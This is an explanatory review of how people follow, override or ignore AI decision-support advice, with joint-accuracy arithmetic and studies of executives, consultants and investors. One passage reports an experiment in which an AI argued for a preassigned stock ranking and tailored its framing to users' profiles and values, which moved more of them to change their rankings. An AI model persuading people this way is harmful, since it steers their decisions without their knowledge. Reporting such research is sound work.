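# How people follow, override or ignore AI advice, and what that does to the safety of the joint decision

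## Reliance, override and the arithmetic of a joint decision

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation, score or analysis and leaves the final decision to them. A bank might use one to advise a loan officer, a hospital to advise a radiologist, or a court to advise a judge on bail. The person and the AI form a combined system, and its decision is what matters to the borrower, patient or defendant. That decision depends on both the quality of the advice and how the person responds to it.

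Reliance means acting on the AI's advice. It is a behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. A client may also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

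Overreliance is following AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the user has seen, and it may prevent an error or cause one. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, can lead to overreliance. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, can lead to underreliance. A single mistake doesn't prove either tendency, because a careful person who cannot check the advice will also follow some that is wrong.

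Researchers have sorted users, including executives, into archetypes: those who hand the decision over to the AI, those who distrust it, and those who follow its advice selectively. It is still unclear whether these patterns come from the person or the situation, although the word "archetype" suggests a fixed trait.

### Strategic, tactical and operational decisions

Management writers divide decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions are rare, long-term commitments, such as buying a company. Tactical decisions allocate resources and set prices over the medium term. Operational decisions are routine choices about single cases, such as whether to pay a claim or which box to use for an order. The management scholar Robert Anthony described an early version of this scheme in *Framework for Analysis*, in which strategic planning sets the guidelines for management control, and management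 control sets them for technical control. He saw no sharp boundaries between the levels.

The levels differ in how much a user can learn about the adviser. A claims handler sees thousands of recommendations a year and may learn where the system fails. A board that buys a company once every five years has no such record to learn from, and it never finds out how the option it rejected would have turned out.

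Armed forces use the same terms in a different order, and their doctrine places the operational level above the tactical one. Commanders at the operational level plan campaigns and major operations, and tactical units fight the engagements within them. In a defence document, "operational" AI therefore does not mean AI for routine case work.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers studied bad reliance on automation before current AI existed. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is when an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring the machine or to favour it in their decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, which they attributed mostly to false alarms.

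Designers often cause false alarms by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose one in a thousand runs of a machine has a fault, and a detector catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy runs. It will give about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who starts to ignore the detector is responding to experience of mostly false alarms, even though it has never missed a fault.

In this scheme, designers and managers commit abuse when they automate whatever they can without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator to do the rest. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so a user's poor reliance on automation may begin with a designer's or manager's decision. They also noted that individuals differ widely, which makes it hard to predict who will use automation and when.

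Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit. Misuse and disuse correspond closely to overreliance and underreliance, but the older terms mostly describe how an operator treats a machine over a stretch of work, while the newer ones apply to each piece of advice, which makes some arithmetic possible.

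### Joint accuracy when there are two options

Take a decision with two options, such as approving or refusing a payment. Let p be the chance that the AI's advice is right, a the chance that the user follows right advice, and b the chance that the user follows wrong advice. An ideal user has a = 1 and b = 0. A case can then end in four ways:

- The user follows right advice, with probability p·a, and the decision is correct.
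- The user rejects right advice, with probability p(1 − a), and the decision is wrong.
- The user follows wrong advice, with probability (1 − p)b, and the decision is wrong.
- The user rejects wrong advice, with probability (1 − p)(1 − b), and the decision is correct, because only the right option remains.

Adding the two correct outcomes gives the accuracy of the combined system:

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

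The AI alone would score p, so the person improves on it only when (1 − p)(1 − b) exceeds p(1 − a). This means the person must override more wrong recommendations than correct ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the same condition using counts of right and wrong overrides.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the person working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so the person is still right 80% of the time when the AI is wrong. The table compares four ways of treating the advice. The last column gives the expected loss per decision, counting a loss of 100 for following wrong advice and 1 for rejecting right advice.

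| How the user treats the advice | a | b | Share of advice followed | Joint accuracy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Uses only own judgment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 74% | 80% | 2.18 |
| Follows selectively | 0.95 | 0.5 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 5.045 |
| Overrides a random fifth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 8.18 |

The person who uses only their own judgment never looks at the advice, but counts as following it whenever their answer matches. This happens four times in five when the advice is right. When it is wrong, the person makes the same mistake one time in five, so b is 0.2, not zero.

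Random overriding gives the lowest accuracy because nine out of ten overrides reject a correct recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues show more generally that when an AI beats chance, a user who cannot tell right advice from wrong can expect at best to match the AI's accuracy, and only by following all of its advice.

The selective follower catches half of the AI's errors but gains only half a percentage point. A 90% AI gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a small rate of mistaken overrides cancels most of the gain. A user who catches half the errors must reject fewer than one right recommendation in eighteen to beat the AI alone. Real users may catch less than half. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. So b, the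 share of wrong advice followed, was about 0.6. At that rate, a user with a 90% AI would have to follow nearly 96% of the right advice to beat the AI alone.

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that when an AI is right 90% of the time, a user who follows less than 80% of its advice can never do better than the AI. Only ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong, so a user who overrides more than twenty must reject more than ten correct ones, which outweighs any errors they fix. The person in the table who relies on their own judgment follows only 74% of the advice, so they cannot improve on the AI.

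In the example, the person and the AI disagree in 26% of cases. In 18% of all cases they disagree and the AI is right, and in 8% they disagree and it is wrong, so the AI is right in about 69% of the disagreements. Somebody who knew only the two track records and cared only about accuracy should side with the AI every time. To do better, a selective follower needs information about the individual case, either a fact the system lacks or a well-founded sense of being sure.

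Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this point into a measurement. They count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, because otherwise there is nothing to choose between. They then compare the user with an ideal decider who has the same information and always picks the answer with the better expected result. They divide the user's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases.

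The distinction changed their reading of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decider would have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from difficulty telling the AI's good advice from its bad. If that pattern is common, urging people to trust a system more, or less, would not address the main problem.

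### Adding the cost of errors

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Weighting errors as in the table gives an expected loss of 100(1 − p)b + p(1 − a), which changes the ranking. The selective follower is the most accurate user, but the person who ignores the AI has the lowest expected loss, 2.18 compared with the selective follower's 5.045. The random overrider is the least accurate by a wide margin but still has a lower expected loss than the user who always follows.

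The safest policy depends on how harmful each error is, and the ranking changes well below the extreme ratio of 100 to 1. In this example, selective following does the least harm only when following wrong advice is between 0.9 and 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Above 4.5, the person's unaided judgment does less harm. If rejecting right advice is instead rated at 100 and following wrong advice at 1, always following causes an average harm of 0.1 per decision, and selective following causes 4.55.

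Two users can be equally accurate and have very different losses. In a hypothetical case adapted from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right 70% of the time. One user follows only 30% of its recommendations, all of them right. Another follows 90%, including every wrong one. Both get 60% of decisions right. If following a wrong recommendation carries a loss of 100 and overriding a right one carries a loss of 1, the cautious user loses an average of 0.4 per decision and the compliant user loses 30.1.

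The F0.5 score, which Schoeffer and colleagues adapt from machine learning, is a milder correction. It combines the share of followed advice that is right with the share of right advice that the user follows, and gives more weight to the first. On this score the selective follower in the table still leads, with 0.946, but the person who uses only their own judgment (0.933) overtakes the one who always follows (0.918). How far the ranking shifts depends on which weights are chosen.

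A weakness of the cost model is that it weights an error by whether the person followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice, rather than by the harm that results. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether the doctor followed a wrong "all clear" or rejected a correct warning. The 100-to-1 ratio fits best where the AI recommends an action and refusing does little harm, as when a system proposes releasing a payment. Releasing a fraudulent payment loses the money, while holding back a good one means making a phone call. Where the AI may advise either for or against acting, each kind of advice needs its own error weights.

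### What the result depends on

The low loss of the person who ignores the AI depends mainly on their errors being independent of the AI's. They make few costly mistakes because they are still right 80% of the time when the AI is wrong. But cases that are hard for people, such as a blurred scan, a forged document or a market with no precedent, are often hard for machines too.

If the person's overall accuracy stays at 80% but they err on every case where the AI errs, their expected loss rises from 2.18 to 10.1, slightly worse than that of the user who always follows. No one could detect the change from their track record. If the selective follower's behaviour stays the same, the person loses their advantage over that user once they are wrong on about 49% of the AI's errors.

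Working with an AI can make a person's errors less independent of the AI's. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two AI systems, one trained on balanced data and one on data in which dengue was far too common. While working with the skewed system, participants chose dengue more and more often over the 60 cases, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice. The study was small, its participants were laypeople, and the analysis of change over time was added to the original plan. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a person's first answer remains an independent check after long exposure to the same adviser.

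The model also treats p, a and b as fixed and separate, which they may not be. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people tended to overrely on highly skilled AI agents and underrely on less skilled ones. People may therefore check a better system less. With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice no longer guarantees the right answer, so the formula overstates the human's contribution.

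Some decisions have no p. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. In corporate strategy, the right answer, if there is one, may often stay unknown for years. An executive's handful of good overrides is also weak evidence of skill. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a person who follows seven of ten recommendations at random, from an AI that gets seven of the ten right, has an 18.3% chance of beating it by luck.

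### Measuring reliance when the user answers first

To learn whether advice changed a decision, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided without it. The usual method is to ask twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Schemmer and colleagues use this sequence to define four outcomes, all of which begin with a disagreement:

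- Correct AI reliance: the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person switched.
- Incorrect self-reliance, or underreliance: the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person did not switch.
- Correct self-reliance: the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person did not switch.
- Incorrect AI reliance, or overreliance: the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person switched.

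Two ratios measure how well a person distinguishes right AI advice from wrong. Among cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the advice. Among cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues regard perfect scores as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern to detect.

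We can calculate a and b from these ratios and the person's accuracy alone, h, if we assume that errors are independent and that nobody abandons an answer the AI has just confirmed. Then a = h + (1 − h) × relative AI reliance, and b = (1 − h) + h × (1 − relative self-reliance). With h at 0.8, the selective follower in the table has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of 62.5%.

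Schemmer and colleagues measured both ratios in an online experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance was 71.87%. When the interface highlighted the words that led to the AI's classification, relative AI reliance rose to 38.87%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. Participants mostly kept their first answers, though these were right only a little more than half the time.

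That stubbornness was more reasonable than it looks. The classifier behind the advice was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half the advice shown was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. A participant who sensed that the advice was right only half the time had little reason to follow it. Both ratios describe how people responded to a particular adviser, and it is risky to apply them to a better one.

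A person can agree with the AI without relying on it. In the worked example, the person who never looks at the advice still agrees with it in 74% of cases. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because the final answer would probably have been the same anyway. Many experiments use looser measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found eight that reported how often users agreed with the AI and eight that reported how often they switched. Neither rate shows whether users were right to agree or switch.

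Definitions of overreliance differ on the same point, which is how to classify cases where the person and the AI both start with the wrong answer and the person keeps it. Ten of the 22 studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, under which this is overreliance. Another ten use the view that Schemmer and colleagues introduced, under which it is not reliance at all. The b in the formulas above includes these cases, so it is appropriate for measuring how much harm the combined system does but misleading as a measure of how much the AI influenced the person.

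Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice lets researchers measure reliance, but it also seems to change how much people rely on the advice. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Schoeffer and colleagues replotted data from Tejeda and colleagues (2022), whose participants classified everyday images. Those who answered first followed the AI less than those who saw its advice at once, and their final answers were less accurate. Many workplaces also show the advice together with the case, so there is no first answer made without it.

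### Three ways of deriving types

Researchers sort users into types using questionnaires, observed workflow, or models fitted to users' choices. The same person may fall into different types depending on the method.

Questionnaires measure how far people trust a system or intend to act on its advice. They are cheap to run and can cover decisions too rare to observe, but they record attitudes rather than behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely followed the AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A typology based on such answers is therefore a moderate guide to what people will do.

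Observing workflow means recording what people hand over, check and reuse. This suits long exchanges with an AI, which have no single recommendation to accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, recorded the keystrokes and screens of 40 freelance developers as they built web applications with AI tools. For each step done with AI help, the researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is the share of steps saved, so a job scores 0.4 if it takes six steps with AI and would have taken ten without it.

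Developers with a one-hour limit averaged 0.451 and those with four hours averaged 0.308, but the share of AI-written code they kept did not clearly differ between the groups. In general, developers who offloaded more understood their own program less well. However, one cluster offloaded fairly heavily and still understood their program well, apparently because they were using the tool to learn, so heavy use alone does not mean that a user is careless.

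Researchers can estimate how much people rely on AI advice by fitting a model to their decisions. They specify how a person with a given skill and readiness to defer would choose, then find the values of both that best reproduce the recorded decisions. Tejeda and colleagues built such a model to infer people's reliance strategy without asking them to answer before seeing the AI's advice. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model's assumptions, including those about how people would have decided alone.

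A simpler method applies fixed cut-offs to measured choices. Von Felten and colleagues divided their participants by whether each relative-reliance ratio was above or below 0.33, the chance level with three diseases. With the skewed AI, 39 of the 46 participants counted as self-reliant: they kept to their own answers and seldom took good advice. With the balanced AI, only 7 of the same 46 did, while 20 counted as collaborative and 11 as AI-reliant (the published counts leave the other eight unassigned). Both systems were wrong in exactly half of the cases shown, but the difference in their pattern of errors was enough to move most participants from one type to another.

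## Executives deciding on investments

In *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021), Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding of ESCP Business School in Berlin sort executives into skeptics, interactors and delegators, based on how they treat an AI's advice on strategic decisions.

Skeptics do not follow the recommendation. They want to understand the details before they commit, and they dislike relying on a system whose workings they cannot see. Interactors treat the AI as one tool among many and weigh its advice against their own view. Delegators largely hand the decision to the AI, which makes them feel they are taking less personal risk.

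The types come from a study in which Meissner and Keding asked 140 senior US executives to consider investing in a new technology that might open up business opportunities. They told each executive that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended the investment, then asked how likely the executive would be to invest, how much money they would commit, and what AI input they preferred. Depending on their decision style, some executives committed up to 18% more than others on identical advice.

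### From four decision styles to three types

A decision style is the way a person usually makes choices. Meissner and Keding use four. Rational decision-makers are structured and logical. Intuitive-spontaneous ones rely on emotion and tend to decide impulsively. Dependent ones look to others for help, and avoidant ones put decisions off.

They cite research for these styles on the General Decision Making Style questionnaire, in which people rate how far they agree with statements about their own habits. Bedwell (2025), in *Decision-Making Styles and Models of Decision-Making*, says that the questionnaire has five styles because it separates intuitive from spontaneous, and that a person can have a primary and a secondary style or move between styles.

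Meissner and Keding only partly explain how the styles correspond to the types. They report that rational executives seemed reluctant to lose autonomy, which fits the skeptic, and that avoidant executives were happy to delegate, which fits the delegator. "Others", who appear to be the interactors, accepted the AI's recommendations but were also confident deciding without it. By elimination, these would be the intuitive-spontaneous and dependent executives, though Meissner and Keding do not say so. Dependent executives would be an odd fit, since they by definition seek support and might well delegate.

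The text gives no cut-off scores and no rule for classifying an executive who scores high on two styles. It also does not report how many of the 140 belonged to each type, and neither does the press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2021) or the summary by ESCP Business School. Readers therefore cannot tell how common delegators are among senior executives.

Keding said in the press release that the same behavioural patterns remain relevant whether or not AI is involved. The ESCP summary makes the stronger claim that people don't change their decision-making styles. The study only weakly supports either claim, because the article describes no executives deciding without AI. Some evidence also suggests that styles can change. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared the effects of a traditional scenario-planning workshop and one that used AI on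 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms. Both workshops shifted the managers towards intuitive styles. The study was small, but if a workshop can shift managers' styles, it is doubtful that those styles can be used to sort people into lasting types.

### One recommendation and no outcome

The investment was hypothetical, as CIO Dive noted, so it never succeeded or failed, and the study cannot show which executives decided well. An executive who committed $11.8 million instead of $10 million would probably do better if the technology succeeded, but would lose $1.8 million more if it failed. The cost formula does not help either, because using it requires knowing how often the advice is right.

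Every executive also received the same recommendation, to invest. An executive who likes new technology might have invested anyway, but would still appear to be following the AI. The article mentions no comparison group that considered the investment without an AI recommendation, so the 18% gap could reflect different appetites for investment rather than different responses to AI.

Giving people different recommendations solves this problem. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions chose a portfolio, saw one of two AI-generated recommendations, and could then revise their choice. Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, they could measure how much of the difference in advice reached the final portfolios. For example, if the recommendations were 80% and 40% shares, and the two groups' final portfolios averaged 60% and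 50%, a quarter of the difference would have reached the portfolios. A general liking for shares would raise both averages, so it would not be mistaken for reliance on the advice.

Each executive also made only one decision, so an interactor who weighed the AI's advice against their own judgment and agreed with it would look the same as a delegator who accepted it without thinking. Telling them apart would take several decisions, some with good advice and some with bad. The researchers who sorted management consultants into three workflows, by contrast, observed a whole task.

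Finally, 18% is the largest gap, and the text does not include a measure of how much executives with the same style differed from one another. If the styles were equally common, there would be 35 executives in each. If the amounts within each style also had a standard deviation of half their average, the margin of error on a gap between two styles would be about 23%, which is more than 18%. The real spread may have been smaller, but the 18% is hard to interpret without knowing it.

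### The risks claimed for skeptics and delegators

Meissner and Keding warn that skeptics can have an illusion of control, becoming too confident in their own judgment and underestimating the AI's. Delegators, they warn, may shift responsibility by treating the recommendation as personal insurance in case the project fails, and so take unjustified risks for the company. Meissner and Keding also credit delegators with deciding faster and breaking deadlocks.

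These risks are plausible, but the study's design could not test them properly. Researchers would have to compare skeptics' confidence with their accuracy to show an illusion of control, and accuracy could not be measured here. To show that shifting responsibility leads to unjustified risks, they would also need to know which risks were justified.

The consulting firm BCG studied companies that gave AI tools human traits or put them on the organisation chart (reported in Fortune, 2026). According to Kropp, who discussed the findings with Fortune, ordinary employees felt able to shift accountability from themselves to the technology. This suggests that how a company presents a tool can encourage people to pass on responsibility, whatever their usual decision style.

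Meissner and Keding describe interactors as willing to trust AI analyses and act on them, but name no comparable risk for this type. That willingness helps only when the analyses are good, and interactors in the study never received a bad recommendation to reject. The advice to mix the three types in a team so that their tendencies balance out has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the types make opposite mistakes. No one can check that assumption without knowing which decisions were mistakes.

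### Decision style as a predictor of reliance

*Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's decision-making patterns predict how much they rely on AI, using a task with right answers. The 810 participants were volunteers aged 12 to 90, not executives. The researchers used the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire to score them on three patterns: vigilance (searching carefully for information before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in a hurried and anxious way) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others). Buckpassers resemble delegators, and vigilant people resemble the analytical executives whom Meissner and Keding call skeptics.

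Each participant judged ten statements about food as fact or myth, such as the myth that pregnant women should eat for two. They could answer right away or ask to see ChatGPT's verdict and then its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong. The researchers warned participants that the AI might be inaccurate.

Participants who scored high on buckpassing behaved more like the delegator type, but the differences were small. High scorers looked at the AI's verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for low scorers. About 20% of high scorers said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low scorers. Participants who opened an explanation spent an average of 14 seconds on it, and each extra point on the 12-point buckpassing scale was associated with 0.4 seconds less. After Mei and colleagues adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion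 of AI, the link between buckpassing and looking at the verdict was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The three questionnaire scores together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether participants looked at an AI verdict. The model explained 47% when it also allowed for other differences between participants and between statements. So how often participants consulted the AI varied a great deal, mostly for reasons the scores did not capture.

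More vigilant participants spent longer on the AI's explanations, about half a second for each additional point on the vigilance scale. There was no sign that they consulted the AI less or felt they relied on it less. Careful, analytical people may respond to AI advice by checking it rather than refusing it.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between styles. High buckpassers got 68% of statements right and low buckpassers 71%. The quality of the advice made a much larger difference:

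| | Saw the AI's verdict | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 90% correct | 84% correct |
| AI was wrong | 23% correct | 57% correct |

With six right verdicts and four wrong ones, these figures imply about 63% accuracy for those who looked and 73% for those who did not. On these figures, looking would improve accuracy only if the AI were right more than 85% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of looking, because people may have looked mainly when they were unsure. Even if looking did lower accuracy by ten points, the difference in style would matter little here. High buckpassers looked eight percentage points more often than low buckpassers, which would lower their accuracy by less than one point.

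### AI advice compared with human advice

Executives differ in how they use AI advice, but they may still lean towards it on average. *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* (Keding and Meissner, 2021) reports an experiment in which 150 senior executives responded to short written scenarios about investment in research and development. Advice from an AI system made their choices more favourable and led them to rate the quality of the decision more highly. They trusted the AI more than a human adviser and thought that a process involving AI was more structured.

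Keding and Meissner's result is better described as a preference for advice from an AI than as overreliance, which is their term. Their vignette was about an imaginary project, so no outcome could prove the advice wrong. The preference is reasonable if AI systems do give better investment advice than people.

Other investors have shown the opposite preference. *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (University of Auckland, 2024) reports that investors were most likely to believe human analysts, then a combination of human and AI, and were most sceptical of AI alone. A meta-analysis described by the American Marketing Association suggests one reason the results conflict. People generally prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but rate AI advice as equally valid when they are only judging it. Executives' decisions in vignette experiments have no real consequences, so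 these experiments might make AI advice look more acceptable than it would be with the company's money at stake.

However, real payments do not always restore the preference for human advice. The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index. Each fund had the lower charge on one of two fees, but one fund always cost less overall, and participants earned more for better choices. Both good and bad advice influenced them more when it came from an AI than when it came from a human financial adviser.

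Without advice, about 64% of participants chose the better fund. When a neutrally presented chatbot recommended the better fund, 87% chose it. When it recommended the worse one, only 34% chose the better fund, so 66% followed the wrong advice. By the joint-accuracy formula, the chatbot would have to be right more than about 57% of the time to improve participants' choices overall.

Financial knowledge gave only limited protection against bad AI advice. Participants who chose to invest larger sums generally knew more about finance, and more than 87% of them picked the better fund unaided, but fewer than half did so after a misleading AI recommendation. Even if good advice had brought this group to 100%, the AI would need to be right at least 74% of the time to improve on their own judgment. Telling participants that a chatbot belonged to a bank that might profit from their choice did not measurably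 reduce its influence.

Trust may not explain all of this influence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI framed its arguments to suit their demographic profile and values. Of these, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, but they did not rate the AI as detectably more trustworthy or correct. The stocks were comparable and no ranking was right, so the experiment cannot show whether the change did any harm. It does show that people can rely more on an AI without their attitude to it changing much, which a typology based on attitudes would miss.

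### Forecasts with a checkable outcome

Share price forecasts can be checked against the actual price, whereas the hypothetical investments have no outcome to check. Dataconomy (2025) reported an experiment in which executives forecast the price of shares in Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast with other executives or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, before giving a revised forecast. The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, and their forecasts were worse than those of the executives who talked to their peers.

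Biases in the chatbot's forecasts may be part of the reason. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in a share's returns, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals were too narrow. An executive who relied on such a forecast without adjusting it would make the same errors.

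However, the executives all forecast the price of one stock, Nvidia's, so their forecasts are not independent tests of judgment. If the price had risen further, the same optimism would have counted as accurate. The study also cannot separate the harm done by ChatGPT from the benefit of talking to colleagues, because the executives who used ChatGPT did not discuss their forecasts, and the others had only discussion. A group with both would show whether discussion corrects the chatbot's optimism, and would be closer to how a board would use a chatbot.

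Language models predicted better than people in a study with a larger set of outcomes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well language models, 346 managers and three investors with business degrees predicted which of 30 US technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the predictions were made before the results were known. They were scored by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation to the actual one. The human forecasters scored between 0.04 and 0.45. Several models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74.

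Gemini ordered about 79% of pairs correctly and the best human about 60%. If their errors were independent, Gemini would be right in about 71% of the pairs on which they disagreed. A skeptic who always kept their own answer would be wrong in most of those disagreements, while a delegator would do well. Hybrid teams of humans and AI did not beat the best model. But a delegator has to choose a model before the results are known, and the researchers only learned afterwards that Gemini was the best. The task was also narrower than most strategic decisions, because the managers were predicting what a crowd would fund rather than committing their own company for years.

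Managers may struggle to turn a capable model's help into better decisions. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis and colleagues asked 348 people to predict which of two start-ups would be more successful, with or without a language model and with or without time pressure. Using the model changed how participants thought about the problem but did not significantly change how well they predicted. It also increased information overload and left people feeling less ownership of their analysis. These results and those of the Kickstarter tournament are consistent with this possibility, but they are not directly comparable because the start-ups differed.

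The design of an AI tool may affect how executives use it. Csaszar and colleagues cite an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues (2026) that compared a general chatbot with a "copilot" that routes users' requests. The system people used determined whether they evaluated its output critically or passively delegated to it. This suggests that the same manager could be an interactor with one tool and a delegator with another.

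## Management consultants solving a business case

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes how 244 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to solve a business case with a correct answer. The consultants left a much fuller record of how they worked with the AI than the executives classed as skeptics, interactors and delegators, who each responded to a single recommendation about a hypothetical investment.

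The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands should receive investment and defend the choice in a memo to its chief executive. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that they worked from interview notes and business data on each brand, used GPT-4 as they wished, and gave interviews afterwards. Graders scored each memo on whether it named the right brand and how persuasive it was. The researchers analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges with the model, about 20 per consultant.

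### Who selects the work and who determines the method

Candelon and colleagues sort the consultants by who selects what needs to be done and who determines how to do it. Here, "what" covers choices such as whether to compare the brands' growth, and "how" covers the method, such as which formula to use and who does the calculation. Either the person or the AI can make each decision, which gives four combinations. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

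| | Person determines how | AI largely determines how |
|---|---|---|
| Person selects what | Centaurs, 14% | Cyborgs, 60% |
| AI selects what | None | Self-automators, 27% |

Cyborgs talked with GPT-4 at every stage of the work. They decided what to find out, but left much of the analysis and drafting to the model. A cyborg might tell GPT-4 to answer as a brand strategist, have it analyse the brands one at a time, point out that two of its answers conflict, then add missing figures and ask it to redo the analysis.

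Centaurs used GPT-4 only for subtasks they chose. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked how to calculate an industry's growth rate from 2013 to 2017, then applied the formula in Excel. Other centaurs asked for background on an industry or had the model polish text they had written.

Self-automators handed the whole task to GPT-4. They copied all the data into one or two prompts and submitted the output. According to the institute, 44% of them changed nothing in the text, and the rest made only superficial edits.

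A company that only counted how often its staff accept AI output could not tell these workflows apart. Candelon and colleagues point out that a cyborg may revise an answer many times and then accept the last version without changes, which looks the same in the data as a self-automator accepting the first answer.

None of the consultants let the AI select the work while deciding for themselves how to do it. Candelon and colleagues attribute this to people who give up control over what to do also tending to give up control over how. A simpler explanation may be that the assignment already specified what to produce, so the consultants had little reason to ask GPT-4 what to work on. This combination could occur elsewhere, for example in a hospital where software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans and the radiologist reads them in the usual way.

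An earlier version of the typology had no self-automators. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on the same experiment, described only centaurs and cyborgs, both as successful ways of using AI. It placed them on a spectrum of how closely people combined their work with the AI's. The venture capitalist Tunguz found the difference between them "a bit nebulous". The two questions make the difference clearer, but someone still has to judge when in a long conversation the AI has taken over the method.

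### Accuracy with and without GPT-4

The 244 appear to be the consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case in a larger experiment, which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) report in the final version of the paper. The experiment included 758 people, about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. The researchers gave 385 of them a set of product-development tasks and 373 the brand case. Within each group, they randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after short training in writing prompts. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a measure of their ability.

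The product-development group had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, from dividing the market into segments to drafting a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the steps and worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their answers about 32% higher on average. The 2023 draft reported a quality gain of more than 40%. Consultants who scored in the lower half on their first task improved the most.

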